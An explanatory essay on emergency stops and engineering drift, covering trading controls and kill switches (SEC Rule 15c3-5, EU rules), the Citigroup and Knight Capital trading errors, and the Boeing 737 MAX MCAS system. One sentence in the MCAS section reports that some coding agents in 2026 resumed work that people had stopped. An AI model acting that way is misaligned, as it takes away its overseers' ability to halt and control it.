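Fast trading programs could already send more than 1,000 orders a second. At that rate, 30,000 orders go out before a monitor running 30 seconds behind shows the first one. The SEC's example assumed a two-minute delay and an average order of 300 shares at $20, which gives 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

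In 2009 Southwest Securities, a broker, announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after another broker trading through it had far exceeded its credit limits. The exchange had sent Southwest alerts during the day, but the trading continued until the day ended. In Japan in 2005, a trader at Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares for one yen each. Under the exchange's rules, nobody could cancel the resulting trade. A simple check against the market price would have blocked the order.

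That comparison would miss the problem in the SEC's example, where every order is for an ordinary amount at an ordinary price. Only a check on many orders together can catch it. If the broker caps the client's total at $10 million, it will accept 1,666 of these $6,000 orders and reject the rest, which limits the runaway trading to about 1.7 seconds. The broker also has to count orders as they go out, rather than wait to see which become trades, and the SEC's proposal required this.

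### The case for speed

Traders had several reasons to want the shorter route. When the market moves, a firm that offers to buy and sell the same share on several exchanges has to withdraw its old prices before faster traders profit from them. The Chicago Fed (2010), a regional branch of the US central bank, described reducing delay as a main goal of high-frequency strategies, but warned that errors could grow much faster than in older forms of trading. Sponsored access could also lower commissions, keep a client's strategy confidential and help a broker qualify for volume discounts. The SEC acknowledged the concern that if checks slow orders down, prices may take slightly longer to reflect new information.

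The checks, however, took little of the time. Global Trading's *Land of Sponsored Access* put typical pre-trade checks at about 125 microseconds (millionths of a second), compared with 450 for the network connection and 85 for the exchange's gateway. An ordinary connection through a broker took 4,000 to 8,000 microseconds, according to an Aite estimate in WatersTechnology's *Aite*. If these figures are comparable, clients could gain most of the speed by placing their computers next to the exchange's and keeping the checks. The SEC expected its rule to add 200 to 500 microseconds to orders that had used naked access, but even 500 microseconds is one sixty-thousandth of a 30-second monitoring delay.

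A trader who arrives 125 microseconds after a rival may lose the whole trade to that rival. A broker that kept its checks could therefore lose clients to one that dropped them, even if both brokers would have preferred a safer market. Requiring every broker to run checks removes much of that problem, because all of them have to accept some delay. This seems to me the best answer to the objection that checks put a broker at a disadvantage, and the SEC made a similar point about a level playing field. Brokers can still compete by making their checks faster or cheaper, though, and the SEC worried about a "race to the bottom" in which they would skimp on risk controls.

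The SEC estimated that 1,295 brokers would together spend about $103 million to set up the controls the rule required and $101 million a year to maintain them.

### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

In November 2010, the SEC unanimously adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange (SEC, 2010). These checks must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. A broker must keep the checks under its direct and exclusive control, with limited exceptions that let another registered broker do part of the work. It must also regularly review whether the checks are effective.

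The requirement for exclusive control addressed a weakness of naked access. A client under pressure to trade quickly is poorly placed to decide how tight its own limits should be. The proposal allowed brokers to buy the software from an outside vendor, as long as the vendor was independent of the client and the broker's own staff set the limits.

The SEC (2011) postponed some of the rule's requirements, including the one on credit and capital limits, to give brokers more time to develop and test their systems. According to PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025), the rule still requires a yearly certification from each broker's chief executive. But the legal duty to have working checks does not guarantee that they work, and Knight Capital broke the rule in 2012.

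### Europe's kill switch

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of the unexecuted orders it has sent to any trading venue. Under the same article, Article 12, the firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Without that information, staff might have to choose between cancelling everything and letting a faulty program continue.

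Firms asked whether they needed a single button to cancel orders for every kind of asset and every client. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2017), answered that they had to be able to cancel any or all of their outstanding orders, but that in practice this did not require a single button. A firm may therefore have several ways to cancel orders, and someone has to know which to use.

Trading venues need a kill function too. The companion regulation for venues, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), hosted by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), requires them to cancel a member's orders if the member asks and is technically unable to cancel them itself. Venues must also be able to act when erroneous duplicate orders fill the order book. This gives the firm a second way to stop, which may still work when its own computers have a fault.

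These controls can cancel waiting orders but cannot undo completed trades, so a kill switch works best when somebody notices the trouble early.

The rules also require a firm to set out its testing methods before it deploys or substantially updates a trading algorithm. Britain kept this duty after leaving the EU, and it still appeared in the FCA's *Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017) after an update in October 2025. Once a year, the firm must assess itself and write a validation report. According to the FCA's summary, the report covers the algorithms, governance, business continuity plans, stress tests and overall compliance. The summary does not list the kill switch separately. Unlike a proof test, a self-assessment could presumably cover the switch without anyone cancelling an order.

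### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a trading error at Citigroup on May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain. To offset part of a client's trade, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the order screen's field for index units instead of the one for dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion across 349 stocks in 13 countries.

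Another field, which multiplied the units by their price, should have revealed the mistake. But the price feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1. The trader saw −58,000,000, took it for the expected value and carried on. Other fields showed the true total, but the trader did not check them.

A window then opened with 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. Some came from hard blocks, which no individual trader could override. Most came from soft blocks, and one click on "Override soft warnings" dismissed them all. One soft block applied to the whole basket, with a limit of $100 million, but it also needed market data that was missing that morning, so its warning, far down the list, was only that the total value could not be found. A final window showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

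| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks rejected part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The algorithmic trading system refused more | 7 | $7 billion |
| An algorithm began selling the rest | 284 | $189 billion |
| Controls suspended orders during the selling | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders with no suspension remained active | 42 | $24.6 billion |
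| Citigroup sold shares before the trader cancelled | | $1.4 billion |

The controls helped limit Citigroup's sales to about 0.3% of the mistaken basket, but that was still 24 times what the trader had intended. The choice of algorithm also limited the damage, since it was designed to spread the sales over the whole day. It sold about $100 million a minute on average, so it would have passed the intended $58 million in roughly 35 seconds. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

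A hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the company never extended it to the European desk. Like the red button at Buncefield, this stop was missing rather than decayed. The existing hard blocks applied to each stock separately, with a dollar limit of $2 billion, so an enormous basket could pass as long as no single part of it was too large.

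Another control that had drifted suspended sales of a stock if the price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, as the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. This was sensible at the time, but nobody reviewed the new setting for more than two years. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders, fewer than it would have at 5%.

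### Fourteen minutes

Two teams should have caught the error while the shares were being sold. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on any of the 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff were ringing other trading desks and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. A separate risk team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, twenty minutes after the selling ended, and followed up four hours later.

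The algorithm started at 08:56:40. The trader discovered the mistake at 09:07 while checking a different screen, and cancelled the order at 09:10:30 "after several attempts". About three quarters of that time had passed before anyone at Citigroup knew that the order was theirs, so a kill switch could have shortened only the last three and a half minutes.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of large banks and investment firms, fined it another £33.9 million. Both fines included a 30% discount for settling. The law already required appropriate limits and effective controls, but it left Citigroup to decide what those limits should be. Citigroup added the missing basket limit on May 13, eleven days after the error.

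### The check that looked redundant

An earlier incident at Citigroup is a clearer case of engineering drift. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) traces it to January 2021, when the business side asked technicians to turn off some risk checks in the software that routes orders to exchanges. This seemed harmless because another system already ran the same checks before orders reached that software. But because of a bug, the change also disabled a control that blocked repeated orders, along with checks on volume and price.

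Nobody noticed for four months that the control was off. In May, the routing software began sending orders for one stock at about 600 a second. The company's monitors showed nothing, because the alerts were supposed to come from that control. The exchange spotted the problem at 14:27, and Citigroup's staff had cancelled the original order by 14:45. By then the software had generated 1,066,493 orders. At 600 a second, roughly 650,000 of them came after the exchange had noticed.

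In 2018, Citigroup's internal auditors also warned that weaknesses in its stop controls could leave it unable to monitor properly when someone used a kill switch and when trading resumed. Citigroup committed to fixing these weaknesses by early 2019, and it corrected most of the problems that auditors found over the following years. But it tested the controls in each system separately and did not follow a trade through all of them. Sending repeated test orders along the whole route after the January change could have shown that nothing was blocking them any more.

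## Knight Capital 2012: a stopping rule broken by a code change seven years earlier

In 2005, programmers at Knight Capital, a broker in Jersey City, accidentally disabled a safeguard against repeated orders. It stayed off for seven years, whereas a similar control at Citigroup was off for four months before anyone found out. On August 1, 2012, the software that Knight's safeguard should have restrained traded shares for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

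Much of the public record comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the SEC's case. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings. The firm accounted for about ten percent of all trading in US-listed shares. SMARS, the order router at the centre of the case, accounted for about one percent or more.

### How the router knew when to stop

SMARS, Knight's order router, received "parent" orders from the firm's other systems. It filled each one by sending one or more "child" orders to exchanges, depending on how many shares were available there. Power Peg, an old function of the router, used a counter to add up the shares that the child orders had bought or sold. When the total reached the size of the parent order, the counter signaled the code to stop sending child orders.

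Suppose a client wants 1,000 shares and the router sends child orders for 100 at a time. After the tenth trade, the counter reads 1,000 and the router stops. Without the counter, the router would send an eleventh child order just as it sent the first.

Soon after the accident, George Michaels, a former technologist at Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, guessed that the software, Power Peg, had no way to stop, although it originally did have one. In WatersTechnology's *What Went Wrong at Knight?*, he compared it to the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which keeps fetching water until the place floods.

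### Nine years of small changes

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. An order carrying the right flag, a yes-or-no setting, could still activate it. In 2005 programmers moved the counter earlier in the router's sequence of steps so that another application could use it, which disabled the counter inside Power Peg. Nobody retested Power Peg afterwards, probably because it was no longer in use.

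*The Knight Capital Disaster*, an account that draws partly on insiders and that its author calls second- or third-hand, reports that the 2005 change made the automated tests for Power Peg fail, and that the programmers deleted the tests because the function was obsolete. If so, the tests had revealed the fault seven years before the disaster. But the account differs from the SEC's on several points, including the number of servers, so this claim is plausible but not established.

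In July 2012 the New York Stock Exchange got permission for a program offering better prices to individual investors, due to start on August 1. Knight wrote new router code for the program. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag to mark orders for the new program. According to the insider account, Knight had chosen a compact message format for speed, and it had no spare flags. RootLogic's *Twenty-three lines of YAML and a half-billion-dollar morning* argues that firms keep retired flags because removing one from every live system usually costs more than leaving it alone.

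The broken code did no harm as long as nobody set the flag. Once Knight reused the flag, any server still running the old software would treat an ordinary retail order as an instruction to start Power Peg.

Technicians installed the new code a few servers at a time, beginning on July 27. This normally limits a faulty update to a few machines at first. One technician failed to copy the code to one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. According to the insider account, the cause was instead a script that skipped a server under maintenance and still reported success. Since the exchange's program had not begun, customers had no reason to send flagged orders, and the eighth server showed no sign of trouble. Knight tried the new feature on one live server, according to the same account, but the trial went well because that server had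 the new code.

### Ninety-seven emails and 212 orders

The first warning came at 8:01 a.m. on August 1, when pre-market orders reached the router and an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error labeled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. Anyone who did open one might not have been alarmed, because Power Peg was supposed to be disabled.

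When the market opened, seven servers handled the retail orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totalling 397 million shares, an average of nearly 19,000 trades per parent order. Another part of Knight's system registered the parent orders as filled, but that information never reached the router.

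Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than ten percent. Wizzard Software rose from $3.50 at the previous night's close to above $14, according to Wagner (2012), in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*. The TRADE reported that the exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six. According to Fox Business' *Knight CEO*, Knight's chief executive, Tom Joyce, complained that SEC rules had "hamstrung" the exchange.

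Knight first put its loss at $440 million. Knight Capital Americas' *Annual Audited Report* gives $457.6 million, and WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* gives a total cost of $461.1 million. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes, although the final figure also depended on the price Knight got for the unwanted shares. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) reported that Goldman Sachs agreed to buy them at a discount. Knight's share price fell by three quarters in two days. Investors rescued the firm with $400 million in return for stock convertible into 73% of it.

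### Looking for the cause while the router ran

Knight's staff knew almost at once that there was a problem, whereas at Buncefield and in Citigroup's London office most of the delay passed before anyone knew. Senior people saw large positions building up when the market opened, and the exchange contacted the firm "within minutes", according to its chief executive. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues found that total trading volume on the exchange was 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. It peaked at about six times the average at 9:58. If Knight had disconnected the router at 9:35, it would have lost about $50 million at the average rate, and probably less because the trading was still accelerating.

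The technology team instead tried to find and repair the fault while the router stayed connected to the market, although disconnecting it did not require knowing which line of code was wrong. Two people briefed on the matter told Bloomberg News that staff looked through eight sets of software before they identified the cause. Nobody can predict how long a diagnosis will take, and every minute was expensive for Knight.

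Someone had to decide to stop the system, and Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in an incident like this. The SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, somebody would have had to interrupt customers' trading on a suspicion, at a firm that handled a tenth of the market. Joyce said in the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012) that a kill switch should not shut down a whole firm over a problem in one area. That is a good reason to be able to stop each part separately, which Knight could not readily do with its router.

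The information available to staff made the decision harder. The unwanted shares collected in the "33 Account", which temporarily held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled order. Because the account took in shares from several sources, nobody could quickly tell where these were coming from. The main monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened. It raised no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. In heavy trading it also fell behind and gave inaccurate figures.

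The 33 Account had a $2 million limit. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, a rate that would have passed the limit in less than a second. The limit didn't stop the trading because Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Even a $100 million limit, if connected, would have stopped the router after about 41 seconds.

Such a limit would also have to add purchases and sales together, rather than count only the difference between them. Digital-AI-Finance proposes a rule that would halt all trading once the firm's net position passed $1 billion. But by the end, Knight's purchases and sales totaled $6.65 billion and differed by only about $350 million, so a limit on the firm's net position might never have taken effect.

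Knight ran most of its error checks on orders before they reached SMARS, its order router. The 212 parent orders were genuine, so they would have passed those checks. SMARS then multiplied them, and there was no adequate check between the router and the market. A price cap applied to some orders in SMARS, but not to those that, like these 212, arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have exposed the problem within moments. According to the insider account, Knight left the risk checks to the servers before SMARS because it had built SMARS to be fast.

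### A rollback that spread the fault

During the 45 minutes, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. A rollback, which returns software to its previous version, is a standard response when trouble follows an update. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013), the engineer John Allspaw asks whether anyone should be surprised that people responding to a fault in new code would try this. The previous version had been running without trouble until a few days earlier.

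The old Power Peg code had caused no trouble because no order carried the flag that activated it. The flag was part of the incoming orders, so removing the new software did not remove the flag.

| Software on the server | Order without the flag | Order with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | Handled normally | Power Peg starts and does not stop |
| New version | Handled normally | Handled correctly under the new program |

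After the rollback, flagged orders kept arriving, and all eight servers now responded by starting Power Peg. To roll back safely, the team would also have had to stop the flagged orders or remove the flag from them. A rollback is safe only if the old software receives the same kind of input as before.

The rollback also made the trouble harder to stop and to understand. Until then, switching off a single server would have ended the runaway trading. Anyone who compared the servers would also have seen one misbehaving while seven worked, which points strongly to a difference between them. After the rollback, all eight had the same fault, so comparing them would no longer have revealed that difference.

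Repairs can also cause less dramatic cases of runaway trading. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) draws on interviews at more than 30 organisations. One trading firm said that fixing the error behind one runaway program had introduced the bug that caused a second. Runaway programs were more common than the researchers had expected. Two thirds of the proprietary trading firms they interviewed, and every exchange, had experienced at least one.

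### The kill switch that did not fail

People often describe the Knight incident as a case of a kill switch that failed or that nobody could find. RootLogic writes that the old code traded "until a kill switch could be found", and *The Knight Capital Disaster* describes someone finally flipping the kill switch at 10:15. Other traders at the time also assumed that a kill switch would exist. Howard Tai of Aite Group told the New York Times that every firm where he had worked had an automatic one as a last resort.

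The SEC's order does not mention a kill switch. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting SMARS when the router itself malfunctioned. Knight eventually stopped the orders, so it must have had some way to do so, but there is no evidence that anyone tried a purpose-built switch and found it broken. *Exchanges Bank on 'Kill Switches' to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares* (Flanagan, 2012) reports that exchanges on both sides of the Atlantic were only beginning to put kill switches in place in December 2012.

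The counter had decayed, and the evidence for drift is unusually good. The counter worked while Knight used Power Peg, the SEC identified the change that disabled it, and the effect of that change is clear. Sending a flagged order to the eighth server in a safe environment the day before the failure would also have exposed the fault. At Buncefield, by contrast, a switch could pass the standard test and be left disabled by it.

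The router had no halt. The broken counter explains why the router kept sending orders, and the lack of a halt helps explain why the trading lasted 45 minutes. Repairing the counter in 2005 would have prevented this accident, but it would not have helped with any other fault that made the router send too many orders. Knight knew how to build such stops, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded set limits on profit and loss. Like Citigroup with its basket limit in New York, Knight had the protection in one part of the firm but not in another.

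The Chicago Fed's list of controls that might have contained the loss includes limits on a firm's order rate, its position during the day and its losses, as well as a kill switch. The limits can take effect without anyone making a decision.

### Reviews that began with a list of controls

Knight had reviewed its controls the year before, when the SEC's rule on pre-trade checks came into force. Compliance staff worked with the business and technology departments, mainly to list the existing controls and confirm that they worked as intended. They concluded that Knight complied with the rule.

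This kind of review checks existing controls, so it could not reveal that one was missing. The staff did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order. They would have done better to list every system that could send orders to the market and ask what would stop each one.

Later reviews had the same blind spot, and incomplete paperwork made them harder. The written description of Knight's controls at first left out a trading group responsible for a large share of its orders, and it left out another important trading desk until July 2012. Staff spent considerable time correcting the description before they could evaluate the controls, and they disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate controls or only to confirm that they existed. In March 2012 Joyce signed the yearly certificate, which stated only that Knight had "processes"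 to comply with the rule. The SEC accepted that this wording was an unintended error but still treated the certificate as defective.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011. After a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, one of its desks kept using the test data to set prices in the real market on Monday morning. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million, about a sixtieth of the loss in August 2012. Knight limited that system to market hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade and added a line to a checklist. The second measure was a useful automatic stop, but it covered only the system that had just failed. Nobody asked whether other systems could also send mistaken orders with nothing to block them.

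On his blog Kitchen Soap, Allspaw warns against reading the SEC's order as an explanation of the accident. He argues that a regulator compares what a firm did with what the rules require, and has little need to find out why people's actions made sense to them at the time. The order does not explain what convinced the technician that all eight servers had the new code, or whether staff had learned to ignore emails like the 97 because they had seen similar ones before. Allspaw also distrusts phrases such as "reasonably designed", because people tend to judge a design by its outcome, which would make Knight's controls adequate on July 31, the day before the accident.

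The criticism is strong against some of the SEC's findings. A second technician might have spotted the missed server, but it is easy to recommend a check once you know which mistake it would have caught. The criticism is weaker against the finding about capital limits, because the rule's requirement on those limits had already been in force for eight months. One reader made much the same reply beneath Allspaw's post. Nobody needed to foresee the Power Peg failure to see that a $2 million limit would not stop an order if it wasn't connected to anything.

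Knight paid a $12 million penalty, roughly what it had lost every 70 seconds, on average, that morning. The SEC (2013) said this was its first case under Rule 15c3-5. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it deployed software, controlled its routers, linked capital limits to orders and responded to incidents. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, by the law firm WilmerHale, advised other brokers to consider the SEC's allegations carefully when judging their own controls, including whether they could halt a malfunctioning system.

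## Boeing 737 MAX: automation that gained power while pilots' ways of interrupting it shrank

Unlike Knight Capital's staff, who had no ready way to halt their router, pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had several ways to interrupt the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that adjusted the aircraft's tail. But during development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and removed or weakened some of the ways of stopping it. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, and on March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. All 346 people on the two aircraft died. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

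### How pilots trim a 737

An airliner's horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at its tail. Hinged panels along its rear edge, the elevators, move with the pilot's control column, and pulling the column back raises the nose. The whole stabilizer can also tilt slowly. Pilots use this tilt, called trim, to balance the aircraft without constantly pulling or pushing the column. If the stabilizer is tilted too far nose-down, the pilot has to hold the column back to compensate. Because the stabilizer is much larger than the elevators, it can overpower them if it is tilted far enough, however hard the pilot pulls.

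Pilots usually trim a 737 with thumb switches on the control column, which run an electric motor that moves the stabilizer. The autopilot and other software can run the same motor. Pilots can also move the stabilizer by hand, by turning two large wheels beside their knees that connect to it through cables.

### From a narrow purpose to a broad one

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided to put larger engines on the existing 737 rather than design a new aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, explains that the old engines hung only 17 inches above the ground. Boeing therefore mounted the new ones higher and further forward.

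This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. (If the angle is too high, the wing stalls, meaning that it loses lift.) In one certification test, a tight turn at high speed, the pilot should feel the column resist smoothly, but on the MAX the resistance slackened. Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, which did not solve the problem, and then turned to software. MCAS would tilt the stabilizer nose-down during the turn, which made the column feel heavier. The aim, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), was to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. (The FAA, the Federal Aviation Administration, certifies American aircraft.)

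In this first form, MCAS activated only at high speed, when there was both a high angle of attack and a strong g-force, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Then test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On March 30, 2016, a year before certification, the program's leaders approved a version that worked at low speed and could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. It also had to work without a strong g-force, so the g-force reading could no longer serve as a second check on the angle-of-attack sensor.

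The larger limit is less drastic than it looks, because air presses less on the tail at low speed and the stabilizer has to tilt further to have the same effect. Boeing considered high speed the critical case and left its safety analysis unchanged. A team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities examined this decision in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Boeing had analysed revision C of the software requirements, but the team found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after that. Boeing added the low-speed function in revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. Boeing's reasoning about speed also had a gap. The stabilizer stays where MCAS leaves it, so if the aircraft then accelerates, the same tilt pushes the nose down harder.

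### One sensor, and a rating that depended on the pilots

Every MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them. The sensors stick out into the air, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases of sensor damage on American aircraft since the early 1990s. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether a single sensor failure could mislead MCAS. Six months later, an employee answered a similar question by saying, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor was faulty.

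The sensors had not changed since the previous 737, which helps explain how this weakness got through certification. When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, regulators look at the changes and whatever the changes affect. The sensors affected MCAS without being affected by it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that regulators also examine "areas affecting a change". Knight's old server software had also stayed the same while the orders reaching it changed.

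According to the blog roy737, Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS command as "major", one level below the failures that require more rigorous fault analysis, which are those rated hazardous or catastrophic. Boeing reasoned that a pilot could hold the nose up with the elevators alone and trim to relieve the force on the column. The pilot could also use the switches that cut off the trim motor, but would not need to. The rating therefore depended on pilots being able to counteract MCAS, and any change that made MCAS stronger or their controls weaker should have prompted a review of it.

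Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training. At a 2013 meeting, employees worried that presenting MCAS as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to the speed trim system, an existing function that adjusts the stabilizer in normal flight. About three hours after managers approved the stronger version, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not determine whether the chief technical pilot did.

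Boeing replies that it told regulators about the wider operating range many times and that FAA staff observed it in flight tests. That is compatible with the Joint Authorities Technical Review's finding that information about MCAS had gone to separate groups in separate documents, and that nobody had updated some of the certification plans to cover low speeds.

The growth of MCAS is a good example of engineering drift, since the extension solved a real handling problem and nobody meant to make the function harder to stop. The effort to avoid drawing attention to MCAS was deliberate, but the records suggest it was meant to save money and training time.

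### Four ways to interrupt the trim

A pilot's most natural response to a dropping nose is to pull back on the column. On earlier 737s, pulling against the automatic trim opened a switch that halted it, so pilots could stop the trim before they understood what was wrong. But MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, as in the tight turn that first required it, so Boeing made it bypass the switch. An earlier version of MCAS, on the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker, does let pilots deactivate it by pulling back. Boeing could therefore build an MCAS with such a stop, though the tanker may have had different needs.

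The thumb switches also stopped MCAS, and they could move the stabilizer back. But when the pilot let go, MCAS reset, and about five seconds later it could start again if the sensor still showed a high angle. The FAA's review of the aircraft (2021) listed this as the second safety issue, after the reliance on a single sensor. The switches did not keep MCAS stopped the way an emergency stop keeps an ordinary machine stopped, because using them to correct the stabilizer also reset MCAS. In 2026, some coding agents also resumed work that people had stopped.

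Boeing had concluded that several unwanted activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would fully restore the trim after each. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives speeds that show how much depends on this. With the flaps up, MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second and the thumb switches moved it by 0.2. Suppose that a pilot responds four seconds into each activation:

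- MCAS has moved the stabilizer 4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees.
- Undoing this takes 1.08 / 0.2 = 5.4 seconds of continuous trimming.
- A pilot who lets go after three seconds recovers only 0.6 degrees and is left with an error of 0.48 degrees.
- After five such rounds the error is 2.4 degrees, almost as much as one full activation that nobody interrupts.

In June 2016, MCAS kept countering a Boeing test pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft during a low-speed manoeuvre. An engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, except that a pilot might fight MCAS and over time end up badly out of trim.

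The third way was a pair of cutout switches between the pilots. On the previous 737, one switch disconnected automatic trim and the other disconnected the thumb switches, so a crew could turn off the software and still trim electrically. On the MAX, either switch disconnected both. The change made no difference to crews who followed Boeing's procedure, which had always told them to use the two switches together, but it meant that pilots on the MAX could not turn off MCAS and keep the thumb switches, the fastest way to reverse its trim.

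After that, they had only the hand wheels. The force needed to turn one grows with the aircraft's speed and with the size of the trim error. A crew therefore needed to restore the trim with the thumb switches before using the cutout switches, or they might find the wheel too stiff to turn. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force needed to turn the wheel, and that the training syllabus did not specifically cover how it changed with speed. The team asked the FAA to make sure the procedure emphasised the order of these steps and to consider what would happen if a crew got it wrong.

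### What three crews tried

The night before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft to Jakarta with the same fault. The captain used the cutout switches, and the pilots trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. Afterwards the captain reported the airspeed and altitude warnings but not the nose-down trim or the use of the switches, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification in Lion* (2019). The maintenance engineer did not realise how serious the fault was, and the aircraft took off again the next morning. As with the sticking gauge at Buncefield, people had managed the symptom well enough to keep operating, and the record did not show how serious the problem was.

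KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account of the crash, attributes the emergency to one sensor that read too high, in a passage that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes. That error triggered a stall warning that shakes the control column, false airspeed and altitude displays and, once the crew had retracted the flaps, MCAS.

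The captain kept trimming the nose back up with the thumb switches as MCAS activated more than 20 times. Neither pilot used the cutout switches. Their manual did not mention MCAS, and the investigators thought a crew unaware of it might mistake it for the speed trim system, which moves the stabilizer more slowly. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed in shorter bursts that did not keep up with MCAS. According to AirInsight, the aircraft entered its final dive within seconds of the first officer saying "I have control".

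Eight days after the crash, Boeing issued a bulletin on the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes using the cutout switches. The FAA made the procedure mandatory the next day. Neither document mentioned MCAS, which Boeing explained to airlines on November 10.

The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, about 40 seconds after MCAS first activated, according to Ethiopia's accident investigators. The switches kept the next MCAS command from moving the stabilizer. But the crew had only partly restored the trim, and the engines were still close to take-off power, so the aircraft accelerated past its maximum operating speed. The first officer tried to trim by hand and said it was not working. About two and a half minutes after using the switches, the crew apparently turned the motor back on and gave two brief nose-up commands with the thumb switches. About five seconds later, MCAS pushed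 the nose down again, and the pilots could not recover.

### The four-second assumption

Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly to an MCAS malfunction within four seconds, one to recognise it and three to react. In that time MCAS would move the stabilizer only a little over one degree, which the pilot should be able to overcome.

The three-second reaction time came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who deliberately wait before correcting a fault they know is coming. It goes back to at least 1968, when crews constantly watched the autopilot. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported it. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer to react than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event. FAA studies of general aviation pilots, who typically fly smaller private aircraft, found that some took many seconds and a few took minutes.

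Boeing also had contrary evidence from a November 2012 simulator session, in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". From July 2015 Boeing noted this in its internal requirements for MCAS, next to a typical reaction time of about four seconds, but it did not tell the FAA. The July 2015 version still had the 0.6-degree limit, so Boeing had reason to worry about slow reactions before it made MCAS stronger.

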